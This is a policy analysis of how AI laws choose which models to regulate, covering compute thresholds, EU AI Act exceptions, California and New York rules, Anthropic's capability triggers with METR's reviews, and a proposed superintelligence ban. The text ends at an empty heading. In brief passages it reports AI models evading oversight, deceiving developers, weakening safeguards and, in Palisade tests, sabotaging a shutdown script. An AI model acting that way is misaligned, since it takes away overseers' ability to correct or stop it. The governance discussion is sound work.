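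Computing thresholds can miss specialized models, because a narrow skill can be dangerous without much general ability. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, released Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or 2% of California's threshold. Later that year researchers used smaller models from the Evo family to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked in the laboratory.

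These viruses don't infect people, and Evo 2's developers had voluntarily excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. No frontier model law required them to do so. The 2023 executive order would have required them to report the model, which used 22 times the computing in the order's biological threshold. Lowering California's computing threshold would not cover such models, because SB 53 applies only to models trained on a broad range of data and designed for general use.

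### How many models cross each line

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations in its *Data on AI Models*, starting with GPT-4. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, among the first above 10^26. The number of models above each threshold has probably risen a good deal since then.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26. These are median estimates from April 2025, and the number of new models above each threshold grows faster every year. A regulator staffed to examine 30 models could struggle with 165.

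Outsiders can't count the models precisely because many developers don't publish their training compute. When Epoch AI lacks better information, it looks for models that score as well on benchmarks as those known to be above the threshold, then estimates their training compute. This is a sensible way to build a database, but it reverses the law's approach of using compute as a proxy for capability, and it can overestimate the compute used to train an efficient model. Regulators are in a better position because they can require developers to provide the figure.

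### Whether compute is good enough as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of risk. Regulators could then use other evidence, such as tests of what a model can do, to decide which precautions it needs.

Training-compute thresholds have several advantages. A developer can estimate its compute at almost no cost before training begins, while there is still time to prepare, whereas a capability test needs a model to examine. Because computing is expensive, a high threshold exempts most small companies and university researchers. A developer that cuts its training compute to avoid the rule usually ends up with a weaker model, unless it has found a more efficient training method.

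In a 2024 paper, Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. She concluded that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The DeepSeek models are evidence for her first point. A threshold has to catch most of the dangerous cases, and a fixed compute threshold catches fewer of them as methods improve.

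Hooker's second conclusion depends on how a law treats models below its compute threshold. Under the European Act, the Commission can still designate V4-Pro or V4.1-Flash as posing systemic risk, even if their training compute is low. Europe's threshold therefore works roughly as Heim and Koessler recommend, provided the Commission looks for capable models below it. In California and New York, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with a tenth of the required compute creates no duties under either law, however well it performs. Hooker's criticism applies much more strongly to these two laws.

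Supporters of the state laws could reply that new dangers usually appear first in the largest models, so by the time a smaller model can do the same things, researchers will have studied the risk and others will have had time to prepare. This is plausible for cyberattacks, where software companies can use that time to fix their products. It is less convincing for help with making biological weapons, because defenses such as vaccines take longer to develop and a small model that anyone can download is harder to control than a large one that a company runs on its own servers.

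Lawyers can close some of the gaps without abandoning compute thresholds. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) acknowledges that thresholds are imprecise but supports their simplicity, and it explores ways to address methods such as distillation and the reuse of existing models. New York's original clause on distilled models was an attempt to do this. A separate threshold for biological models would also help, but it would need a definition of a biological model that developers could not avoid by mixing in other data.

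Epoch AI observes that regulators must either cope with a growing number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would keep the number of models manageable but would also exempt more models as capable as those the law was written for. The Commission can change its threshold without a new act of the European Parliament, while California's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

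*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing used in that run. It forecasts that such a rule would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But developers could not tell whether their models were covered without knowing how much computing that run had used, and most leading companies keep such figures secret.

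## Exceptions in AI laws for military, research, open and internal use

A model that exceeds every computing threshold can still fall outside most of an AI law because an army uses it, it is still in development or its developer never sells it. The EU's AI Act has exceptions for military and national security systems, research and openly released software. It does not expressly exempt models that a company uses only in-house, but it is unclear how far the Act covers them.

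The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a simplification package, amended the Act in July 2026. None of the 11 changes listed in an online guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, rewrites these exceptions. But the package gave companies more room to test unfinished products on the public and added two bans that also apply to open software.

### Military and national security systems

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as armies and intelligence services.

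The word "exclusively" stops a company from exempting a civilian product from the Act by finding one military customer. Suppose a company makes a program that searches recorded video for particular faces. If it sells the program only to armies and intelligence services, the Act does not apply. If it also sells to police forces, the program must meet the Act's high-risk requirements, although the army's use of it stays outside the Act. If an army lends a military system to the police, even temporarily, the police must make sure it complies. The high-risk requirements will not apply to such programs until December 2027, because the July package postponed them by 16 months.

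It is harder to tell how the exclusions apply to general-purpose models, because the military exclusion mentions only AI "systems", while the research exclusion mentions "systems or AI models". A company that sells one model to both hospitals and a defence ministry must therefore still meet the Act's duties for that model. (Claude, the subject of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, has both kinds of customer.) But the Act does not cover a targeting program that the ministry builds on the model. The developer might test whether the model helps people make biological weapons, but the Act would not require anyone to test whether the targeting program can distinguish a tank from a bus.

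The European Commission's original 2021 proposal excluded only military systems. National governments wanted to exclude national security too, and the final wording dates from the last stage of negotiations, according to the Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars. The governments had a good legal argument, because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. For military AI, *Recital 24* of the Act's preamble, as published by Mishcon de Reya, also calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework".

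The case for excluding private companies that work on national security is weaker. According to IViR's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, the exception contravenes earlier EU case law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a government ordering telephone companies to hand over customers' data could not escape EU privacy law merely by invoking national security. The court could therefore narrow the AI Act's exception in a future case. It would also have to separate national security from public security, which police forces protect. The Act might exempt a program that looks for terrorist suspects when an intelligence service runs it but cover it when the police do, although a mistake could harm an innocent person in either case.

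The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, has a looser exception in its AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. States need not apply the convention to activities "related to" the protection of their national security interests. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption" and says it covers any type of entity. For example, a government could plausibly argue that a database an intelligence service shares with an immigration office is related to national security, even though it is not exclusively for that purpose.

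The European Commission (2025) stresses that exempt activities must still comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. These conditions do limit the exemption, but states already had the human rights duties. The Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence completely, because the organization's founding statute gives it no role in defence.

Other rules cover military systems better than intelligence ones. EU countries must conduct a legal review of new weapons under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, so the gap is mainly for targeting software that officials do not treat as part of a weapon. Intelligence services answer to national oversight bodies and to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2021, eight years after the first applicants went to court, that court found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated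 the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorized it. A regulatory gap remains for AI surveillance because courts can condemn it afterwards, but often nobody outside the service has to check its error rate before it is used on people.

### Research and development

The AI Act has two research exclusions of different durations. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development until a company sells a system or puts it to use. Article 2(6) covers systems and models that someone develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and these can stay outside the Act permanently.

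The usual defence of both exclusions is that regulation should not slow science. Developers also can't show that a system meets the Act's requirements until they have built most of it, and an experiment that stays in the laboratory is unlikely to hurt the public.

The EU AI Act doesn't define scientific research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, looks to the EU's law on chemicals for a definition. That law separates scientific research, which takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, from research aimed at a product, such as work on improving a factory's production process. By analogy, training a small model to deceive people to find out whether safety training removes the deception would be scientific research, while finding ways to make AI chips run more efficiently would be product research.

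Pistillo acknowledges that neither scale nor purpose reliably separates scientific research from commercial development. The Large Hadron Collider is large, but it is plainly a scientific instrument. And a company may discover a new way for models to learn, publish it as science, and then use it in its next product. The word "sole" should exclude research that the company always intended to use commercially, but regulators would struggle to prove that intent.

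The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which have a separate procedure under the Act. Until July 2026, this procedure was open only to certain high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. It now also covers AI in products such as medical devices. The developer must send a test plan to the national authority, and in countries whose law allows it, the plan is approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days. A test can last up to six months and can be extended by another six. Participants must normally give informed consent, and inspectors can make unannounced visits.

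Member states can now also set up their own schemes for testing AI in products such as cars and aircraft. The developer and the authority must agree on the plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. Unlike other tests, these schemes do not require that people be able to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions. This omission makes sense, since nobody can reverse a car's decision to brake, but it makes the other safeguards more important.

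The research exclusions leave little or no gap for ordinary products, because the Act applies once a company tests its system on the public or starts selling it. The largest commercial models also get some scrutiny during development. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

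Dangerous research exposes a gap. A model that designs viruses, built and used only for science, could qualify for the permanent exclusion. Laboratory safety rules would cover the viruses researchers grow, but they were not written to control who can use the design software. The Council of Europe's convention handles research somewhat better on paper, because it excludes systems that are not yet available for use unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

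### Openly released models

The AI Act treats open software in two ways. It excludes open-source AI *systems* unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's bans or have transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Developers of open general-purpose *models* stay inside the Act but are exempt from three duties:

| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
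|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Required |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is foreign | Exempt | Required |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | Does not apply | Required |

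To qualify for the open-source exception, a developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer can't charge for it. A licence that requires very large companies to get separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences have done, might not qualify.

The European Commission says that open models support research and innovation and are transparent by nature. This is a good reason to drop the documentation meant for companies that build on a model, since they can download and examine it themselves. The case for dropping the documentation meant for authorities is weaker, because nobody can learn from a model's weights how its developer tested it or how much energy the training used.

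Releasing a model openly should not excuse its developer from assessing systemic risk. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a dangerous fault or block a criminal's account. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't recall it, and users can remove its safeguards with a little further training. Developers of open models say the remaining duties are harder for them because they can't see how people use their models and may never learn of a serious incident. That is a reason to require more testing before release, while the developer can still withhold the model.

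The cutoff gives open developers a strong reason to care about the computing threshold. Pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for instance, took 3% less computing than the threshold. If the model counts as below the threshold and its licence qualifies, DeepSeek could skip all three duties and the work on systemic risk, unless the Commission designates the model.

The July package made the rules for open systems stricter in one respect by banning, from December 2, 2026, AI systems that produce sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Open-source systems were never exempt from the Act's bans, so the new ones apply to them too. A developer breaks the law by releasing a system intended for such images, or by failing to take reasonable precautions when people can foreseeably and repeatedly make them with its system. The package's preamble lets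 regulators consider how a developer distributes its system when they decide which later corrections are reasonable. An open developer could hardly fix every copy already downloaded.

The exemption for open models creates only a small gap by itself. It removes some paperwork, but a company that uses an open model in a high-risk product must still make that product comply. Most of the danger comes from capable models below the computing threshold, whether open or closed. California's SB 53 has no exemption for open models.

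### Models used only inside the company

Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, uses the term "internal deployment" to mean making a model available only within the company that developed it. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in its report for February and March 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the public ones.

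In May 2025, Google disclosed how it had been using an AI system internally. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Google's Gemini models, writes many versions of a program, tests them and develops the best ones further. Google said the agent had already improved the company's data centres, its chip designs and the training of the Gemini models on which AlphaEvolve runs. One of the agent's programs had been assigning work to Google's computers for more than a year. The known effects were modest and useful, but the public learned of them only because Google chose to publish them.

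Companies have reason to want internal use left unregulated, because they need to test a model to learn whether it is safe to sell, their research methods are valuable secrets, and customers can't misuse a model they can't reach. However, an agent with access to a company's code and computers could do harm before anyone outside the company knows it exists. It might weaken the safeguards of the models it helps to train, and someone could steal it. If models help build their successors faster, the most important decisions about risk may also come well before release.

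#### How far the EU Act reaches

The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". An unreleased coding agent that employees use in Paris therefore appears to be covered. But the Act places few duties on systems that are not high-risk, and a coding agent usually isn't. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to general-purpose *models*, and only if the developer places them on the market.

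The Commission counts internal use of a model as placing it on the market when the process it is used for is essential for providing a product or service to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that helps choose which employees to dismiss would meet the second condition, while one that tidies up meeting notes would probably meet neither. It is harder to say whether using a model to write training code for the next commercial model is "essential", since the company's engineers could perhaps have written it themselves, only more slowly.

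Pistillo argues for a broad reading of the Act. To do research, a model needs tools and access to computers, so a company normally builds it into a larger system. Under the Act's preamble, a model should count as being on the market when its developer puts it into its own system and starts using that system. He adds that under a narrow reading, the Act would oddly cover weak internal systems but miss those built on the most capable models.

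The strongest point against him is in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. A company could argue that this describes its in-house AI research exactly. A preamble can help courts interpret an article but can't override it. Pistillo himself calls the question open, and only the Court of Justice can settle it. On his reading, the Act would treat five internal uses as follows:

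| Internal use | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Engineers test a model that is still in training | No, because this is development before use |
| Researchers train a small model to lie, only to study it | No, because this is scientific research |
| Staff in Paris use an unreleased agent to improve the next product | Arguably yes |
| Staff in California use the agent and send the results to colleagues in Paris | Arguably yes, because people in the EU use its output |
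| Staff in California use the agent, and nobody in the EU uses its output | No |

The last two cases show that a company could easily move the work outside the Act if it had to, although a global company might struggle to keep research results out of its European offices.

The July package made the Commission's AI Office the main supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose models, including when another part of the same corporate group uses them. This makes it clearer who would inspect an internal agent, but leaves open which duties apply to the model inside it.

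Companies can also sign a voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Signatories must report how they have used a model, including to develop other models, and describe in general terms how they plan to improve it over the next six months with the help of other AI. But BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the report is due before a company places the model on the market. A company that first uses a model internally for six months may not report until most of that use is over, and it may never report on a model that doesn't reach the market.

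#### California and New York

California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. A large frontier developer must explain in its published safety framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a serious chance of one incident that kills or badly injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The developer must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, so the state can learn about a dangerous model before the company releases it, or if it never does.

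The law still requires developers to disclose less about internal models than about released ones. A developer must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others, and the summaries about internal use are confidential. The developer also writes the assessments itself, so an official who receives a reassuring summary can't easily tell whether the assessments were thorough enough.

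Companies below the law's revenue threshold have none of these internal-use duties, so a research startup with no product could use its frontier model to build a better one without submitting any summaries. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's text, so from January 2027 it should apply to internal use in much the same way. The bill the legislature first passed was broader in one respect, because it counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for uses such as training and evaluation.

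Most leading companies have also adopted safety policies with thresholds for AI that can automate research. These policies can be more detailed than the law, but companies can rewrite them. SB 53 makes part of this commitment binding by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Even so, the exception for internal use leaves the most serious gap of the four. EU law may not cover the most capable unreleased models, and the American state laws rely on developers to examine themselves.

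The state laws also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that differing state rules would hold back American companies. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a court ruling or an act of Congress could override one. If either removed SB 53's clause on internal use and no federal rule replaced it, a company in California could use an unreleased model for its own research without having to tell any regulator about the risks.

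## Proposals for defining covered AI capabilities

The California and New York laws do not cover models trained with too little computing, and most of their duties do not apply to companies with too little revenue. Legislators and researchers have suggested other ways to decide which AI to cover, and Congress may soon have to choose among them. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft of a federal law, opens with a title on frontier AI governance.

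### Capability triggers

A capability trigger imposes duties once tests show that a model has a named dangerous ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, contains several. One applies to AI that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. Because such a trigger depends on what a model can do, a developer can't avoid it by training the model more efficiently. Such frameworks have served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

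The main weakness is that the developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and decides whether the results are bad enough. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a well-documented example because the company let METR, an independent evaluator, examine its evidence in 2026.

That threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met by "dramatic acceleration", which requires the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Automated research must also plausibly be a substantial cause of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

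Doubling the rate of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. In the policy's example, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, for a ninefold gain. Making two years of progress in one year would require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, the methods must become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years.

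Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers would have to work. She is at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing grows no faster than before, labor must increase by the square of the speed-up, so finding methods three times as fast takes nine times the labor. Improvements also get harder to find, so she estimates that around ten times the labor is currently needed, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve.

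A company has probably already transformed its research by the time it crosses this threshold, so the warning comes late. Anthropic concedes in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter duties, may be sensible.

#### Who decides, and on what evidence

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. METR has disagreed with them more than once. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. It criticized the sample size, questions and framing of a survey Anthropic cited, and thought the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

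The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but put the gain below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the confidential version called a speed-up of more than two plausible, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but said they might already have crossed the threshold.

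METR also spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. This range is too wide to establish whether the pace of progress has doubled, so whether the rule applies depends largely on who interprets the numbers.

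Outsiders can't easily check that interpretation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That concern is legitimate, since a detailed account of how one company sped up its research could help others do the same. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

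The terms of access also depend on the company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a law that relied on capability triggers would need evaluators who could get the evidence and publish their findings without the developer's consent.

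*Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese news site DoNews, reported that Anthropic said in a November 2 securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold but had not judged any current model to have crossed it. Four days later, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that the decision did not rest on what it had observed from current models.

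Including a company's expectations in the trigger makes sense for a danger that could grow quickly, because a company that waits for proof may already be using the dangerous model. But a forecast is harder to audit than a test result, and a less cautious company could avoid the trigger by forecasting slower progress. A company can also have reasons to predict either faster or slower progress. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and 杨 notes that the disclosure both advertised its technology and warned investors of possible new safety constraints.

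Anthropic does not have to stop when a model meets the threshold. It has committed to delaying its work only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Semafor reports that in February 2026 the company dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Under the current policy, if Anthropic substantially redacts a risk report on models that meet the threshold, at least one outside reviewer must examine the full text. The company also plans to log all critical AI development and to research stronger security.

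Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer could leave the least careful developers to set the pace of development. Its policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must submit risk analyses and whether those analyses are good enough. This would remove the conflict of interest that developers have in judging their own analyses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides some evidence that third parties could do this work, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally.

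### Rules that cover companies

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that regulators cover any company that spends enough on AI research and development. The company's duties would extend to its security, internal use of models and research practices, regardless of which model was involved.

A spending test suits the danger that Anthropic's threshold is meant to catch. METR could not have measured the acceleration by testing one model, because the acceleration also depended on how the company used its models, staff and computing, all of which METR examined. A spending test would also cover a startup with billions of dollars from investors and no product, which California's revenue threshold exempts from the heavier duties, and it would apply before the startup had finished training a model.

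Research spending is easier to audit than a model's abilities, though companies would have some room to reclassify it. For example, a cloud provider could book the cost of computers as general infrastructure, or a developer could pay a separate firm to do part of the research. Counting spending by affiliates and contractors would prevent much of this.

A more serious problem is that a company could develop dangerous AI without spending a lot. DeepSeek estimated that renting the chips for V3's final training run would have cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. If the spending threshold were $1 billion a year, a small company that built on openly released models could stay far below it. The rule would also cover a large company whose AI only recommends films, unless the drafters added a test of what kind of AI it develops.

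Spending is therefore a good basis for choosing which companies need regular supervision, but a poor one for deciding which models are safe to ignore. Using research spending as an alternative to SB 53's computing threshold, rather than as a further condition like its revenue threshold, would broaden the law's coverage.

### A general ban with a list for closer monitoring

Another design would follow the structure of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans every toxic chemical held for a forbidden purpose and uses lists to direct inspections. An AI law could, for example, ban developing or keeping systems for causing mass casualties and separately list the model types that need registration or inspection. Officials could update the list without amending the ban.

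The general ban would apply to a new kind of model as soon as someone built it, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention covered Novichok nerve agents before its members added them to its schedules.

The chemical test is workable partly because inspectors can infer purpose from quantity, and no peaceful purpose explains tons of nerve agent. They can't do this with AI, because one copy of a model can design both medicines and poisons. An inspector would instead have to check who can use the model, what they ask it to do and whether the company keeps records. These checks are reasonable, but a company that wanted to misuse its model could easily prepare an innocent explanation.

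The EU's AI Act already has an updatable list, though not such a broad ban. The list covers high-risk uses in eight areas, such as employment and law enforcement. The European Commission can add a use within those areas if it poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed, but it can't add a ninth area by itself. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the Commission to review the list every year. Until the list changes, the Act usually imposes few duties on a use it neither bans nor lists, even if everyone agrees that the use is dangerous.

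### Thresholds with a scheduled review

Legislators can also keep a simple threshold and require officials to revise it. Developers could then still work out in advance whether they are covered, which is the main advantage of existing compute thresholds.

How often officials adjust a computing threshold matters because training methods improve quickly. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year, a developer could match a covered model with as little as half the computing before an annual adjustment, and with a sixteenth after four years without one.

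The EU lets officials change the threshold themselves, which is faster than having them advise a legislature, as California does. Elected legislators have more legitimacy to impose new duties on companies, but they can veto changes under the EU's procedure. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the Commission's change by objecting within three months, a period they can extend by another three.

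A review date does little if nothing happens when officials miss it. The Pentagon directive is now subject to annual review, yet the deadline for its first revision passed without any public sign of a new text. A statute could set a default, such as halving the computing threshold each January unless the regulator publishes its reasons for keeping it. Over several years, this would bring many more developers under the rules, including universities, so the regulator would need to use its power to stop the cuts.

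Who makes the revisions also matters. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again on July 8, a week before the date of the models that METR reviewed. The July change clarified that the threshold does not apply if overall progress is steady or slowing, even when it is dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic reasonably explains that the trend may continue without accelerating if slower progress elsewhere keeps offsetting the help from AI. But the new wording could exempt a company even after AI has transformed its research. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes and its board approves them, whereas a public regulator might have had to consult critics first.

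### Exemptions that companies must report

A law can require the owner of an exempt system to tell the regulator that they are using the exemption. The notice might be a page long, stating what the system does, who can use it and why it qualifies. Filing a notice costs much less than a full safety assessment and lets officials see whether many companies are relying on the same exemption.

The AI Act has a duty of this kind. As adopted in 2024, it lets a company decide that its system is not high-risk, despite having a listed high-risk use, if, for instance, the system only performs a narrow procedural task. The company must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing the registration requirement to reduce costs, so even a light duty can be an early target when a government wants to cut paperwork.

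Since July, Anthropic's policy has similarly allowed the company to redact a risk report only if it publicly discloses that it has done so. METR likewise published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of the November assessment can't judge the missing evidence, but they know that it exists and roughly what it concerns, so Congress can make a specific request for it.

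A company that hides a dangerous system won't file a notice, so notices are more useful for finding legal activity that the drafters underestimated. The regulator also needs enough people to read them. If 20,000 companies each filed one notice a year and an official spent 15 minutes on each, reading them would take 5,000 hours, the work of about three full-time employees. Investigating 1% of them for a week each would take at least four more employees.

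### One small model under the five designs

Suppose a drug company has a model with 7 billion parameters that predicts how changes to a molecule affect its toxicity. The company distilled it from a larger general-purpose model, training it on 200 billion tokens of that model's output, and only the company's chemists use it.

The danger is realistic. In 2022, researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had set a drug-discovery model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of these chemicals, and a design is only one step towards a weapon, but the model was small and ran on the company's own computer.

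Training the hypothetical model would take 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (200 × 10^9), or about 8.4 × 10^21 operations. If the larger model used 50 billion parameters for each token, generating the training data would add about 2 × 10^22 operations. The total of 2.8 × 10^22 is less than 1/3,000 of California's threshold.

| Design | Result for the drug company | Result if a leading AI company owned the same model |
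|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger | Covered if someone tests for the right ability and finds it | Same, though the company is more likely to run the tests |
| Research spending above $1 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| General ban with a list | Legal for drug safety, illegal for weapons; monitored only if this type of model is on the list | Same |
| Computing threshold with scheduled review | Not covered unless a review adds a much lower limit for such models | Same |
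| Reported exemption | Exempt, but the regulator knows about the model | Same |

The capability trigger targets the danger most directly, but its wording might not cover this model. Anthropic's first threshold for chemical weapons applies to models that can significantly help someone make or obtain a weapon and deploy it. A program that designs a poison but gives no instructions for producing it might not meet that threshold. The drug company would also have to know that it should test for misuse, and requiring every small developer by law to run such tests would be expensive.

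A computing threshold low enough to include this model, under 3 × 10^22 operations, would also cover large numbers of harmless models for translation or customer service. The drafters could limit the threshold to models trained on chemical data, but that might exclude this model, which was trained mostly on text generated by another model.

Reporting the exemption would let the regulator notice that dozens of companies had similar models, ask a few of them for tests, and add the type to a monitoring list if the results were alarming. Reporting alone would not make the model safer. It also works only if the law covers small models in principle and then exempts them. California's definition excludes small models altogether, so their developers have no exemption to report.

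### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a much broader proposal on September 23, 2026. Their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti (2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

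*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. One covers AI whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The other covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The magazine Reason reported in November 2026 that the bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, includes the ability to subvert shutdown commands among the capabilities the bill would prohibit.

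#### Whether it covers models already in use

The word "match" makes the first definition very wide. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic already sells to the public, can write programs, translate, summarize contracts and solve university mathematics problems. It matches or beats an ordinary adult on many such tasks, so the ban could apply to it if that is the comparison. The model could fall outside the definition if the comparison is with the best specialist in each field, or with everything a person does in a job over several months. The summary doesn't specify whom an AI system must match or on how many tasks.

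News reports can overstate the capability threshold for the proposed ban. Cappelletti describes a ban on systems that exceed human ability, which is what most people mean by "superintelligence". The sponsors' wording would also ban systems that only match human ability.

The words "easily modified" widen the definition again. A customer can connect a public model to a web browser and a company's files, or run hundreds of copies that divide up a task. If these count as easy modifications, a developer has to predict what every customer could build. Without the clause, however, a company could avoid the definition by releasing a superintelligent model with one feature switched off.

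A public model may already have had the ability to subvert shutdown commands. In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, OpenAI's o3, which people were then using in ChatGPT, sabotaged a program meant to shut it down in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. OpenAI could still have turned off its servers, so the result doesn't mean that o3 could have resisted the company. A law would need to distinguish a model that edits a script in a test from one that can keep running after its owner tries to stop it.

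No one can safely run a full test of whether an AI could overthrow a government. Regulators would have to infer that ability from narrower tests of hacking, deception and long-term planning. The ban would then have the same problems as a capability trigger, but with criminal penalties. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids, so the ban's vague terms could also make it invalid.

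#### The case for a broad ban

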